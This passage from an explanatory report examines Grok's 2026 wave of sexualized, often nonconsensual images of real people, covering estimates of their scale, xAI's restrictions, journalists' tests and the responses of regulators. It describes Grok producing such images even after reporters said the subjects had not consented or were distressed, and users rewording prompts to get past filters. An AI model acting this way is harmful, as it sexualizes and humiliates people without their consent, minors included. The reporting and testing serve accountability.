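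The three percentages aren't directly comparable because each group counted different things. Bouchaud and CCDH would count a picture of a man in swimming trunks, but the Times would not, because it looked only for women. CCDH and probably the Times would count a fully dressed woman in a sexual pose, but not Bouchaud, who asked only about clothing. CCDH would automatically count a woman in an ordinary swimsuit on a beach, while the Times would count her only if the second model classified the picture as sexual.

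Two of the results are close when only images of women are counted. Bouchaud found that 53 percent of the images in the sample showed people in minimal attire, and that 81 percent of those showed women. So about 43 percent of the sample showed women wearing very little, compared with the 41 percent or more that the Times classed as sexualized images of women. The match is partly luck, since the dates and definitions differ, but it makes a large error by either group less likely.

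If women made up 81 percent of CCDH's sexualized images too, its estimate for women would be about 2.4 million images, still more than the Times's 1.8 million. CCDH's broader definition accounts for some of the difference, and the Times also deliberately chose a cautious figure. The Times's 1.8 million is best read as a minimum for women, and CCDH's 3.0 million as an estimate for everyone under a broad definition.

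The percentages also depend on when the images were sampled, so a figure from any one week can't be taken as typical of what Grok produced. All but one of the days in Bouchaud's sample fall before January, when the trend was still growing. On January 13 and 14, after X had begun limiting the tool, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10 percent of the images it sampled.

### The surge and the comparison with earlier sites

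Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31, when Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini, and January 8. It had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days. The daily average rose about 14-fold, from about 35,000 to about 490,000. A caption in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* gives a peak of nearly 600,000 a day. These totals cover every kind of image, and the Times does not report what share of the earlier images were sexualized.

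CCDH's total suggests that the climb began shortly before Musk joined in. Its period starts two days earlier than the Times's and includes about 200,000 more images. If both groups counted the same way, Grok posted around 100,000 images a day on December 29 and 30, compared with perhaps 16,000 a day in the week before. This estimate is rough because both totals are rounded, but it fits Futurism's report that the trend took off between December 28 and 31.

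Conger and colleagues compare Grok with MrDeepFakes. The site held 43,000 fake sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego. At the Times's estimated rate, Grok posted that many sexualized images of women in a little over five hours.

The comparison is good evidence of how easy the Grok account had made the process, but a poor measure of relative harm. Making a video took far more work than requesting an image in one line, and the videos on MrDeepFakes were pornographic, while many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear. But Grok's images reached people who had not looked for them, often including the victim.

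Oh compared Grok with five other leading websites for such images. TechSpot reports that the five made 79 images an hour "combined", which would mean Grok made about 85 times as many. If 79 was instead the average for each site, the five together made about 395 an hour, and Grok made about 17 times as many. But the comparison may miss undressing services that deliver their pictures privately, so it doesn't establish that Grok made more such images than the rest of the industry.

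### What the estimates don't measure

CCDH could not tell whether a picture was already sexualized before Grok edited it or whether the person shown had agreed, according to an article on Newswav, a news aggregator. For example, if a woman posted a photo of herself in a bikini and asked Grok to replace the cloudy sky, the result would be a sexualized image under CCDH's definition. CCDH also didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't separate edited photos from pictures of people whom Grok had invented from a text description.

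Much of the coverage lost this distinction. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) called all the images deepfakes in its headline, as did the Canadian commissioner when summarizing the research. Conger and colleagues wrote of a "burst of nonconsensual images", though their method could not detect consent. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) was an exception, noting that CCDH had not said how many images lacked consent. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called Grok "a factory for the production of sexual abuse material". That may fairly describe much of the output, but his group's sample can't show how much.

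Bouchaud's report, which also covers 50,000 posts that tagged the Grok account, comes closest to measuring consent. When someone tagged Grok in a reply, the original post belonged to another user 97.5 percent of the time. That figure includes replies that didn't ask for images. Only about a quarter or more of the 50,000 posts did, and many of the others asked Grok questions, such as whether a stranger's claim was true. AI Forensics later described all 50,000 as requests for images, which its original report does not support. Still, together with the requests that Reuters read, the figure makes it likely that most edits involved other people's pictures.

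The totals don't give the number of victims either, because a single photo could lead to many images. Reuters interviewed Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. Users had Grok show her nearly naked, and when she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit versions. Bouchaud counted about 8,500 people requesting 20,000 images, but didn't count the people shown. Only about 6 percent of the images depicted recognizable public figures, which suggests that most of the subjects were private individuals or little-known influencers.

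Ages are also uncertain because the researchers judged how old people looked in pictures that Grok had altered, and Grok may have made a face or body look older or younger than in the original photo. Learning a person's true age would require identifying them. These totals don't show how many images were illegal, since "sexualized" covers everything from a plain swimsuit to a sexual act.

X's count of 126 removed posts is the only figure here based on a judgment that particular images were CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images. It covers only posts that users in Canada reported and X agreed to remove. The gap between 126 and three million comes mostly from these limits and from CCDH's much wider definition, so it doesn't show that the outside estimates were inflated.

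All the large samples also leave out the Grok app and website. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who may have been minors. Outsiders can see only shared or leaked conversations, so the sample can't show how much of all private use was sexual, but it suggests that the worst material was not on X.

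In early January, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to stop child sexual abuse online, warned that it had found topless pictures of girls on a dark web forum, which can be reached only with special software (*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026). The people sharing the pictures said Grok had made them. If that is true, these images were more serious than most of what researchers counted on X, and the researchers' totals would not include them unless the Grok account had also posted them.

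### CCDH's legal dispute with Musk

CCDH was already in a legal dispute with Musk when it published its estimate. In July 2023, X sued the group over research that found a rise in hate speech after he bought the network. Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X accused CCDH of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X also claimed that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping posts, or collecting them automatically.

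Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on March 25, 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024). He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. In a brief, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups urged the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. At a hearing, apparently in late September 2026, the judges seemed skeptical of X's arguments, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court appears not to have ruled since.

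A group that Musk has sued for years has reasons to present its findings about him starkly, and "one every 41 seconds" is an average phrased for effect. The group's arithmetic and definition are therefore worth checking, but its motives are a weak reason to dismiss the estimate, because the Times used different AI models on a much larger sample and also found well over a million sexualized images. xAI did not dispute the details of either estimate. It sent AFP its usual automated reply, and neither company answered the Times.

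## The restrictions of 2026 and the claim that Grok had stopped

X says it began its "crisis protocol" on December 28, 2025, shortly after learning of public concern about sexual images made with Grok. Staff at X and xAI searched for forbidden pictures and acted against the accounts responsible. But the companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that xAI did not restrict the tool itself until January 8, 2026. Almost all the pictures covered by the estimates of 1.8 million and three million appeared in the 11 days between those dates.

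In a privacy assessment it updated in March, X wrote that the incident "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". The commissioner disagreed and called the response insufficient and untimely.

### What each restriction covered

Besides the Grok account and the separate app and website, Grok has a private chat window inside X, which the commissioner's report calls "Grok on X". It is easy to confuse with the Grok account because both are part of X, but its pictures are private by default.

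| Date in 2026 | Service | Users affected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Grok account | Everyone without a paid X subscription | No making or editing of images |
| January 8, according to xAI | Grok account | Everyone | Grok refuses to make sexualized fakes of identifiable people |
| January 14 | Grok account | Everyone, including subscribers | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
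| January 14 | Grok and X | Everyone in places where such pictures are illegal | No images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing |
| January 14, according to xAI | Chat window on X, app and website | Everyone | The same refusals as on the Grok account |
| Early March | Grok account | Anyone replying to a photo whose poster has turned on a new setting | No edits of that photo by tagging Grok |
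| By June 11 | Imagine tab of the app and website | Everyone without a paid Grok plan | No images or videos |
| By June 11 | Chat tab of the app and website | Everyone without a paid Grok plan | A cap on how much they can generate |

The payment rule was the first change that users noticed. On January 9, Bloomberg reported that Grok was telling people on X they needed a subscription to make or edit images, though the separate Grok app still let them do so for free. Siddiqui and colleagues note that critics accused the company of merely charging for an abusive practice.

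A payment rule has some value as a safeguard. Fewer people can make requests, and those who do have an account that X can suspend or report to the police. xAI had made a similar argument in its privacy assessment, writing that limiting use without a login would make bad actors easier to identify and ban. But the rule did not limit what subscribers could request. It probably did not cover X's "Edit image" button either, because that sent users to Grok's website.

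Accounts differ on when the Grok account stopped undressing people in images. xAI told the commissioner that it blocked such requests on January 8, but Futurism wrote in its entry for January 9 that paying users could still make these pictures. The CNN report in CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok can no longer undress images of real people* suggests a slightly later date. In the days before January 14, CNN and outside researchers noticed that the Grok account had begun responding differently to image requests, even from subscribers. X's announcement on the evening of January 14 therefore confirmed a change that had already begun.

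The announcement had two parts, and much of the later confusion comes from treating them as one. The first was a block on editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It applied to every user, but X described it as a limit on "the Grok account".

The second restriction was a geoblock, which denies a feature to users who appear to be in a particular place. Channels TV (2026) reported that X would block images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever such images were illegal. xAI was to do the same in the Grok app. The companies did not name the places. A geoblock also depends on the requester's location, so it does not protect a woman in a country that bans such images from a user in a country that allows them.

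The setting that X added in March gave people some control over their own photos. Social Media Today reported on March 9 that the setting was in the menu for uploading pictures. The person who posts a photo has to turn it on, so it can't help someone whose picture another person has posted.

In April X made Grok's editing easier to reach again. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* (2026) describes a tool, announced on April 7, that lets people edit a photo with written instructions while composing a post. This design is safer than December's because users change a picture before publishing it, instead of publicly altering someone else's post. They can still upload a photo of another person, so the tool depends on the same filters as the rest of Grok.

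The limits on unpaid use of the app and website came last. xAI listed them in its reply to the commissioner's preliminary findings, along with better detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing. It was also testing a system that considers a request's context. By June, free users could no longer make anything in the app's Imagine tab, though they could still make a limited amount in the Chat tab.

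### Naked, illegal or nonconsensual

Musk made his best-known denial on January 14, the day of X's announcement, when he wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Researchers told CNN that fully nude pictures were rare. Their main concern was that Grok had put minors in bikinis and underwear and in sexual positions, which Musk's denial didn't cover. CNN added that people who make such pictures could still face prosecution for child sexual abuse material.

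Musk's denial also covered only what he knew. About a week earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation had publicly warned about topless pictures of girls, apparently from Grok. Musk may have missed or doubted the warning.

In the same post he said that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" and that it follows the laws of each country or state. This covers much less than a promise to require consent would, because editing a stranger's photo to show them in a bikini without their consent may be a crime in one country and lawful in another.

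Musk acknowledged that there could be exceptions when "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected. The companies gave the commissioner a longer version of this explanation, saying that "adversarial users" got around the safeguards with harmless-sounding words. Some users did disguise their requests, but rewording is the obvious way to get around a filter, so their success is also evidence that the filter was weak.

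Musk was more open about invented adults, and said Grok's adult setting could show them naked from the waist up. AI Forensics reported on January 20 that the app and website went further than he had described and could produce full nudity and sexual acts.

The broadest claim is that Grok had stopped making sexualized images of people without their consent. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) attributes the claim to Musk but gives neither his words nor a date. ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) also paraphrases it. Musk may have said this, or reporters may have combined his posts with X's announcement. The known statements by X and Musk from January were narrower.

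Suppose someone in the United States opened the Grok app on January 20, uploaded a photo of a fully dressed colleague and received a picture of her in a bikini. Because she is an adult and not naked, the federal Take It Down Act probably doesn't cover the image. Musk could therefore still say that Grok had produced nothing illegal, and the geoblock might not apply. The block on the Grok account doesn't apply, because the user went through the app. The picture doesn't contradict any of Musk's or X's public statements from January 14, but it contradicts the claim about consent.

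The Washington Post found that American users could still make sexual images in the Grok app after the announcement. PBS also reported that week that the separate Grok Imagine service was still generating explicit images.

Headlines and summaries often left out these limits. CP24's headline included the words "on X", but Engadget reported in April that X had removed Grok's ability to create images of real people in bikinis and underwear. X had never announced a ban that broad, and tests in the weeks after January 14 had shown that Grok could still create such images.

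### The tests by The Verge and Reuters

By February 3, two news organizations had tested the restricted Grok on photos of their own staff. A male reporter at The Verge asked it to remove clothing from photos of himself. According to Engadget, Grok put him in bikinis, fetish clothing and sexual positions, and added genitals he had not requested. It blurred some results but rarely refused. He got these images for free through the app, the chat window on X and the website, which did not require an account.

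xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on January 14 it had extended the Grok account's protections to the chat window, the app and the website for all users. Either those protections did not cover pictures like the reporter's or they did not work. X could argue that its public announcement concerned only the Grok account, which was not among the three services the reporter used, but that defense does not apply to what xAI told the commissioner.

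The Verge's test is weaker evidence on consent because the reporter had agreed to the edits. Grok could not verify this, since the website accepted the photo from a visitor without an account. The test therefore shows that Grok would edit the photo without checking for consent, but a system that let people edit only photos of themselves might have permitted the same pictures.

The reporter found that Grok was more restrictive with photos of women than with photos of men. This may be because most of the January complaints concerned women, and a company that builds filters from recent complaints will catch similar pictures first. xAI has not said whether it treated the sexes differently on purpose. Engadget wrote only that Grok had "maybe" stopped undressing women.

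The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a Reuters test of whether Grok would sexualise photos of people it was told had not consented. Six men and three women, working in the United States and Britain, submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which that person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed.

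| | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualized images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82 percent | 67 percent |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. In 17, they had said the pictures would be used to degrade someone. One reporter in London described a male colleague as shy and later told Grok that the colleague had been abused as a child. Grok made the pictures anyway, and it made more after the reporter said the man had seen them and was crying.

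The reporters did not hide what they wanted, and the warnings gave Grok extra reasons to refuse, so these requests were not "adversarial hacking". A model that interprets requests well should have declined after the first mention of missing consent. The result suggests that Grok was trained badly, or not at all, to treat missing consent as a reason to refuse.

The London case also raises doubts about the geoblock. A lawyer told Reuters that people in Britain who create nonconsensual sexualized images can face criminal prosecution. Either the geoblock failed, or xAI didn't count Britain among the places where such images were illegal, in which case its promise to follow local law depended on its own narrow reading of that law. The Independent doesn't break the results down by country, so the British failure rate is unknown.

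Grok did not produce a sexualized image for 24 of the 98 requests, but it called the request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it did not respond, returned a general error message or produced pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. Some of these may have been technical faults, so Grok may have refused far fewer than 24 requests.

Reuters could not tell whether the drop from 82 to 67 percent came from changes to the model, changes in policy or chance. By a standard statistical test, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if Grok's true rate had been the same in both rounds. That calculation treats the requests as interchangeable, although they differed in wording and in the person shown.

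The percentages are also a poor guide to how Grok responded to the public. The reporters chose requests to probe for failures, and ordinary users' requests may be milder or more extreme. Six of the nine reporters were men, and if Grok's safeguards were stronger for photos of women, a test with more of those photos would have produced fewer images. Grok did put a woman in a bikini after a reporter said that nobody had asked her permission, so the failures were not confined to photos of men. The Independent does not say whether the reporters used the app, the website or the chat window.

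The comparison with other companies is stronger evidence. Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined every time. Anything unusual about the requests applied to the rivals too, so the difference in responses came from the systems. The refusals also show that refusing was technically possible in January 2026.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. The test therefore does not show whether Grok would have made images that American law clearly covers. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. xAI sent its usual automated reply about the "legacy media". Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* appeared on February 3, the day after the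 Post's report.

### The reviews by NBC News and Wired

Journalists looked at Grok again in the spring, this time mainly at pictures other people had made. In April NBC News found that Grok was still producing sexualized images and short videos of real people without their consent. Users had found ways around the January limits. NewsX, an Indian outlet that summarized the review, says the images showed women, some of them public figures, in revealing or openly sexual clothing.

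X's safety team replied that it prohibits users from making "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and from using its tools "to undress real people". These rules were clear and broader than Musk's promise about illegal images. But prohibiting users from making such pictures does not mean that Grok will refuse to make them, and NBC had asked about pictures that already existed. It is also arguable whether "explicit" covers a bikini picture, although the ban on undressing ought to cover it.

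In June, Wired examined hundreds of public links to creations on Grok's website. It found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of real women, including celebrities and a member of Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some showed nudity or sexual acts, and some were realistic enough to pass for photographs. One video shared on X showed Ashley St. Clair, who had sued xAI over such images five months earlier.

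The website does not show when users made each item, so some of these pictures could be older than the January restrictions. Users had posted some of the links on X only days before Wired's review, but the items themselves may be older. Even if they all predated the restrictions, xAI was still hosting them in June on its own website, where it could have searched for them.

Wired could see only what users had made public, so "dozens" is a minimum. It can't be used to estimate what share of Grok's output these pictures made up, because people may share their most striking work or hide the pictures most likely to get them into trouble.

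Neither xAI nor X answered Wired's questions, but the items soon disappeared from Grok's website. X also removed posts that linked to them, for breaking its rules. The removals suggest the companies agreed that at least some of this material was forbidden. They also show that xAI relied on journalists to find it during the same period that it told the Canadian commissioner it had started "proactive checks" of social media sites.

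Wired also tried some of the requests on rival systems. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Gemini refused one but fulfilled another, producing a picture of a celebrity held in a giant's hand. Grok did worse than its main competitors in both the Wired and Reuters tests, which were several months apart, though Gemini's result shows that their filters fail too.

### What improved and what remained unknown

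By mid-January, the share of the Grok account's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 percent in AI Forensics' samples. Reuters also reported in February that the account was no longer producing such images in the same volume, and researchers told Wired in June that the newer filters seemed to have reduced edits that undressed real people. Users on Reddit and on forums for AI-made sexual images complained that Grok had become stricter, which is good evidence because they had no reason to flatter xAI.

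Filters may not have caused all of the fall in January. The payment rule had removed most users from the Grok account by then, and those who remained may have wanted different pictures. Public anger and the threat of suspension may also have discouraged requests. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know how many people asked for such edits before and after, and how often Grok refused.

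In March, X told the commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. AI Forensics measured a larger drop, of at least four-fifths. The figures may differ because X compared different dates or counted only posts that broke its rules. As the commissioner pointed out, X did not say how many violations there had been before, so the number still appearing could be small or very large. xAI gave no figures for the app and website.

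The improvement was weakest there. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people it suspected were minors, and it passed them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that reports illegal content. Henry Ajder, a researcher who has followed sexual deepfakes for nearly a decade, told Wired in June that xAI may have made some changes but had not reached the standard of other mainstream tools.

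In a report of June 11, the commissioner credited the companies with layered safeguards but concluded that they had not shown the safeguards worked. X and xAI rejected a recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show this, but agreed to a yearly audit by an independent firm and to quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards perform. The audit is supposed to cover the Grok account, the chat window and the separate app and website, so it could replace reporters' spot checks with measured failure rates for each. The companies promised these reports only to the commissioner.

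Wired's review appears to be the latest published test of its kind, so the public evidence on Grok's behavior ends in mid-2026. The companies had not yet answered the Associated Press when Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, according to its early account in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The company later said it had promptly tightened its protections in response to misuse, but in that statement it did not repeat the claim that Grok had stopped making sexual images of people without their consent.

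## What regulators and legislators did

By early December 2026, eleven months after the wave of images, neither the European Commission nor Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had published a preliminary finding about them. Three Southeast Asian governments had responded within days in January by blocking Grok altogether. Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion in June but had no power to impose a remedy.

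One difficulty is that many of the laws deal with networks that spread pictures. They fit the Grok account on X fairly well but apply less clearly to the Grok app and website, where xAI's software makes a picture for one person in private.

### The European Commission's case against X

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, places its strictest duties on services that about a tenth of the EU's population visits each month, including X. These services must find and reduce "systemic risks" in their own design. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors among these risks. The main legal question is therefore whether X foresaw the danger of putting an image editor inside a social network and took reasonable steps against it, rather than whether a particular picture was illegal.

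The European Commission opened an investigation into X on January 26, 2026. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two possible failures. X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. It may also have failed to send the Commission a special risk report before launching Grok features with a "critical impact" on those risks.

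The second failure looks easier to prove, because it depends on whether a report reached the Commission before the launch. But X could argue that the "Edit image" button added on December 24 needed no report, because its mobile app had offered the same function since the spring. The Commission would then have to show that making the function so much easier to find was a critical change, or that X should have reported the function in the spring.

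The best public evidence against X is in its own risk reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual reports that X had produced under the law and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". X may contend that Grok is a separate company's product, but Vergnolle argues that it is either part of X's service or a related system, which the law also covers. The Commission has not yet ruled on this.

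If the Commission finds a breach, it can order changes and fine X up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. If X disobeys, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be a €600 million fine plus about €1.4 million for each day of delay. X can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before a final decision. A ban is much harder to obtain because it requires a court's involvement and something close to a refusal to remove illegal content.

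The Commission also said it might impose interim measures (temporary orders during an investigation) if X made no meaningful adjustments, according to the full announcement reprinted by IT-Online. The Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated on November 6, shows no such measures and no preliminary findings on Grok. On December 3, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open.

Ten months without preliminary findings is slow for a case that the Commission promised to treat "as a matter of priority", but it isn't unusual. The same list gives the dates of comparable cases:

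| Case | Opened | Time to first preliminary findings | Time to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first case | December 2023 | 7 months | 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | 15 months | 28 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | 9 months | 19 months |
| Pornhub | May 2025 | 10 months | No fine listed |
| X, over Grok | January 2026 | None after 10 months | No fine listed |

At the pace of the three cases that ended in fines, a fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028.

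On July 15 the Commission accepted an action plan from X, but the plan did not settle the Grok case. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) explains that it addressed breaches involving deceptive design, advertising records and researchers' access to data, for which X had received a €120 million fine in December 2025.

The investigation is also limited to Grok's functions inside X and does not cover the separate app and website. The Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules on August 31, but its list of services under those rules does not include Grok's own. The explicit material that researchers found through shared links from the app and website is therefore largely outside this case.

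### Ofcom and the gap in British law

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a platform must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove such content quickly once it knows of it. The act lists both CSAM and intimate image abuse as priorities. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the official case page, says the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

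On February 3, the day after the Post's report, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. The Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content apply to material that users share with one another or find through a search service, but generally not to a picture that a chatbot makes for one person. If such a picture is pornographic, a different part of the act requires age checks but doesn't forbid making the picture.

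If a man in Leeds uses the Grok app to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the result, Ofcom can't use its illegal-content powers against xAI for generating the image. X's duties apply only once he posts it on X. Posting may harm the colleague more, but xAI is best placed to prevent both the creation of the image and its spread.

In its February statement, Ofcom said that it could not investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images, but that it was still considering a case about age checks. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, slightly overstated this when it summarized the statement as a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

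In February and March, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and its built-in Grok from accounts Ofcom controlled, in what it called a behavioral audit. The audit could yield better evidence than reporters' spot checks because Ofcom can also legally demand X's internal records. Ofcom has not published failure rates from the audit on its case page.

Ofcom narrowed the case in its October 14 update. It had found that accounts that had not proved their users were adults could still see some of the pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside its inquiry into X's duties to protect children from harmful material, without making findings on them. It will now concentrate on X's duties to deal with illegal content and to handle reports and complaints. Those duties matter most for the Grok images, so Ofcom is probably not retreating on the central issue.

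Press coverage made the update sound more dramatic than it was. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) said that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The case page describes changes to age checks for pornography, and says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The article also mentioned Reuters' finding that Grok still sexualized people who had not consented, but did not say that those tests dated from January.

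According to its page, Ofcom is still gathering evidence and will publish a further update "later this year". Before it can fine X, it has to issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. When the case began, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it was vital that Ofcom finish "swiftly" because victims would not accept any delay, Roch Valley Radio reported. Ofcom defends its pace by saying that a decision reached by an unfair process might not survive a challenge.

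### Privacy regulators and the French criminal case

Data protection law avoids two of these obstacles. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is an edited version of it. The law applies to xAI as well as X, whether or not the edited image is public and however much skin it shows. An edit that puts someone in a bikini could therefore be an unlawful use of their data even if no intimate-image law covers it.

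Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation of X and xAI on February 3. According to an Ofcom statement that day, the investigation would cover both the development and the use of Grok, examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and whether they had safeguards against harmful altered images. Later in February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for much of the EU because the company has its European base in Ireland, opened its own inquiry. It cited provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, that require companies to build data protection into product design and to assess risky uses of data beforehand. Fines under that law can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Neither authority appears to have announced a decision.

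On June 11, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image-making had violated the country's federal privacy law. That law lets him recommend changes, but he can't order them or impose fines, and he has to go to the Federal Court to compel a company to act. This helps explain how X and xAI could refuse to suspend Grok Imagine while agreeing to audits and regular reports.

Unlike the other cases, the French case is criminal. On January 2, French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal". Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over suspected manipulation of its algorithms and improper extraction of data, and they widened the investigation to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On February 3, their cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive,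 Linda Yaccarino, for April 20. Musk did not appear, and the prosecutors said absences would not stop them. The case has apparently not led to a trial.

The French investigation matters to the Post's account because the prosecutors have looked at motive. Vergnolle cites a March article in Le Monde reporting that they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy over the deepfakes to inflate X's value. That suspicion goes well beyond the Post's account, which was about a push for popularity rather than the company's value. The prosecutors can seize records that reporters can't, but X's Paris office probably held little about engineering decisions made in California.

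Police have also pursued individual cases. Irish police had 244 investigations involving Grok images by March 3, up from 200 in mid-January, and about half concerned CSAM. Such investigations can help police find the people who requested or shared an image, but they do little to change the tool.

### The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, just after X limited the Grok account to subscribers. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia followed on January 11. The Philippines did so on January 16, and Philippine officials cited laws on child pornography and cybercrime.

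All three countries restored access within weeks. The Philippines did so on January 21, after xAI promised to remove certain tools that raised child safety concerns. Malaysia followed on January 23, after X announced further safety measures, and Indonesia on February 1, after X wrote to the government describing its planned improvements.

These blocks put immediate pressure on the company and probably added to its reasons for tightening Grok in mid-January. They also cut off everyone who used Grok for harmless purposes. The three governments seem to have lifted the blocks on the strength of promises, since none is known to have required a published test first. Reuters' second round of tests, run after two of the blocks had ended, shows how little a general assurance from the company could be relied on, although the reporters were not working in Southeast Asia.

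Other governments took milder steps. India sent X a formal notice that it had failed in its duties of care, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Japan's government summoned X's local representatives on January 9 and gave them written questions. A week later the government had received no answer, and the AI law it was relying on sets no penalties.

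### California and the other states

In the United States, state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection and other state laws, acted first. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced on January 14 that he was investigating whether xAI had broken state law, and two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. An attorney general can require documents and testimony but needs a court to impose penalties or order changes to a product. Bonta does not appear to have announced an outcome.

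Later in January, 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI to press for stronger protections. The letter had no legal force of its own, but it put xAI on notice, which would make it harder for the company to argue that it was surprised by anything Grok did afterward. Several states and the city of Baltimore have since sued.

### What the new rules cover

Three new rules, each binding different people, began to apply during 2026. None of them clearly covers the bikini pictures that made up much of the wave of sexual images.

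| Rule | In force | Who has to comply | Does it cover an adult edited into a bikini? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offense | February 6 | People who create or request an intimate image without consent | Arguable |
| Removal duty under the US Take It Down Act | May 19 | Platforms, after a request from the victim | Probably not |
| EU ban on AI undressing tools | December 2 | Companies that supply such systems or use them professionally | Probably not |

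British law already banned sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent. The new offense covers making such an image or asking for one, so it would apply even to someone who never showed the image to anyone. British law can treat a person covered only by underwear as exposed, so prosecutors could argue that some bikini edits count as intimate images. The offense applies to users and doesn't require xAI to install a filter.

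The Take It Down Act also doesn't regulate the AI tool itself. It requires a platform to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Sophia Rios's client says she had to report a bikini edit for days. The duty did not yet apply in January, and even now it probably wouldn't cover her picture, because the act requires nudity or explicit sexual conduct. A victim also has to find an image before requesting its removal, and other people have often seen it by then.

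The EU ban comes closest to regulating the maker. EU institutions agreed on it in May as part of a package amending the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, and it began to apply on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A second provision bans systems that produce CSAM. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

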